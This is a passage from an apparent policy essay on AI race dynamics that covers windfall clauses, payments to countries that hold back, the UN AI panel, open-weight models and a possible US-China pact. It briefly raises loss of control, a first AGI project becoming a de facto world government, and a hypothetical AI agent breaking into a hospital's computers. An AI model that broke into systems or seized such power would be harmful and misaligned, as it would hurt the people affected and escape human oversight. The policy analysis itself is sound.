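A clause promising away 56% of the prize cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. Both companies are better off, because a smaller share of a safe prize is worth more than all of a prize with a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The leader would do best to give away just enough to reach full safety.

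In this example, if w is at most about 0.67, some version of the clause brings full safety and leaves the leader better off. The leader would therefore sign even if it thought the causes were a worse use of the prize than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues find that companies generally have more to gain when the race is more dangerous. But a leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity is already fully safe, and would only lose money by signing. A clause is most attractive in a close race, so companies that might soon pull ahead should sign before that happens.

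### Why a windfall clause might not work

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once all competitors have signed, so that no company gives up money while its rivals keep theirs. About ten companies in two hostile countries are at or near the frontier, and any one of them could prevent the clause from ever taking effect by refusing to sign.

The winner also has to pay, and a company rich enough to owe a windfall might be powerful enough to ignore the courts. Patell and Guest found the same difficulty with American promises of restraint. If competitors doubted that the winner would pay, they would fear losing as much as before.

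The clause also applies only to the largest profits. Prospect reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make any profit, and that many observers doubted Anthropic's claim of a profitable second quarter in 2026. Companies can race for customers, investors and prestige for years without coming near that threshold. A disaster could happen during that time, and the clause wouldn't have made anyone more careful.

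Investors may dislike the clause too, since it cuts the return on risky projects that succeed. O'Keefe and colleagues would cap the clause's share at half of any extra profit, but if tax took another quarter, an investment that earned 20% would leave its owners with only 5%. That would slow development, which is a drawback if the work is safe. In a race, slower development may be an advantage, because Gan attributes much of the extra danger to the contest for the prize.

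A cap of one half would fall slightly short of full safety in the example, and recent offers have been much smaller. In June 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had told Sam Altman that voluntarily offering 5% of profits was a way of buying off the public. In the example, a 5% pledge raises the leader's safety only from 0.50 to 0.52. Sanders wants a law that gives the public part ownership of the AI companies, which David Sacks called confiscation. Fortune (2026) describes the plan as a public wealth fund that would hold the companies' shares. It could spread money widely, but a fund for Americans would not benefit people in other countries.

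A windfall clause might calm a race between OpenAI and Google, but it would do little to calm the one between the United States and China. Beijing worries less about American companies' profits than about what an American victory would do to Chinese independence, and no donation can compensate for that.

### Paying countries to stay out

Countries that could build dangerous AI might hold back if they got something in return. Besides shares, Forethought would give countries that don't train frontier models cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the promise matters because the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI advanced fast enough, so countries outside it would need strong reassurance.

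The share needed to persuade a country to hold back depends on its chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100 and a country has a 1% chance of winning it, a guaranteed share worth slightly more than 1 is better than racing, even if racing costs nothing. A country with a 30% chance would want more than 30. The 10% that Forethought sets aside for all the countries that hold back could therefore persuade many that have little hope of catching up, but it could not persuade China.

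Benefits that the leader can withdraw are worth less than they appear. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, the order included people in allied countries. A government that had closed its own AI programme in return for access would have no substitute if Washington did this again. Shares that the government owned, or computing centres that it owned on its own soil, would be harder to take away.

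### A voice at the United Nations

The United Nations offers other countries a say, though a weak one. In August 2025, the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year, without telling governments what to do. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

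All member states can take part in the dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a government or inspect a company, and their mandate excludes military AI, so they can't settle the questions most likely to divide the United States and China.

The panel could still be useful. A competitor that sees little danger can keep everyone else racing, and it may be more willing to accept evidence from a multinational panel than from a rival's laboratory. That would help protect countries outside the race, even if their own appeals were ignored. However, the American vote suggests that Washington won't readily defer to the panel.

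Giving developing countries a voice in AI can also improve the technology. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott points out that a system trained by and for Californians is unlikely to work as well in Cameroon. He wants developing countries to help decide what AI should do, and cites the African Union's framework for AI and data as an example of a region setting its own standards. Their involvement would make AI fairer and more useful, but it wouldn't give them any influence over how fast the leading companies move.

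### Spreading power and spreading danger

The fastest way to share AI is to publish the models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the previous year, according to figures Kumari cites. A hospital or company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides. But users can remove a published model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model after discovering that it helps people make weapons.

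Wide access to a sufficiently dangerous system would be reckless. If each of 190 governments had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 85%. If only two governments had it, the chance would be about 2%. But those two governments would hold power over everyone else, and the calculation leaves out how they might use that power.

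The conflict is less severe if countries share some capabilities and restrict others. Forethought suggests that an international project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting, if that proves technically possible. A model that diagnoses disease, for example, does a country a lot of good without making it a military threat. Helpful and dangerous capabilities can't always be separated, since a model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons. Countries could also share decisions without sharing the systems, for example by letting outside inspectors and several governments approve the release of a model that only one government holds.

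A pact between the United States and China could be safe and still leave other countries without a say. The two governments might limit the largest training runs while dividing the benefits between themselves. Their planned incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so if an American AI agent broke into the computers of a hospital in Nairobi, the hospital might not be told. Even so, most countries would probably be better off with such a pact than with an unrestrained race, because a loss of control or a great-power war would harm them too.

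Some other countries have more bargaining power than the two leaders may expect. Chinese companies have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, so an agreement that limited compute would need inspectors in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply chain. These governments could ask for a vote or a share of the benefits in return for their cooperation. Most African and Latin American countries have no chip industry or large data centres to bargain with.
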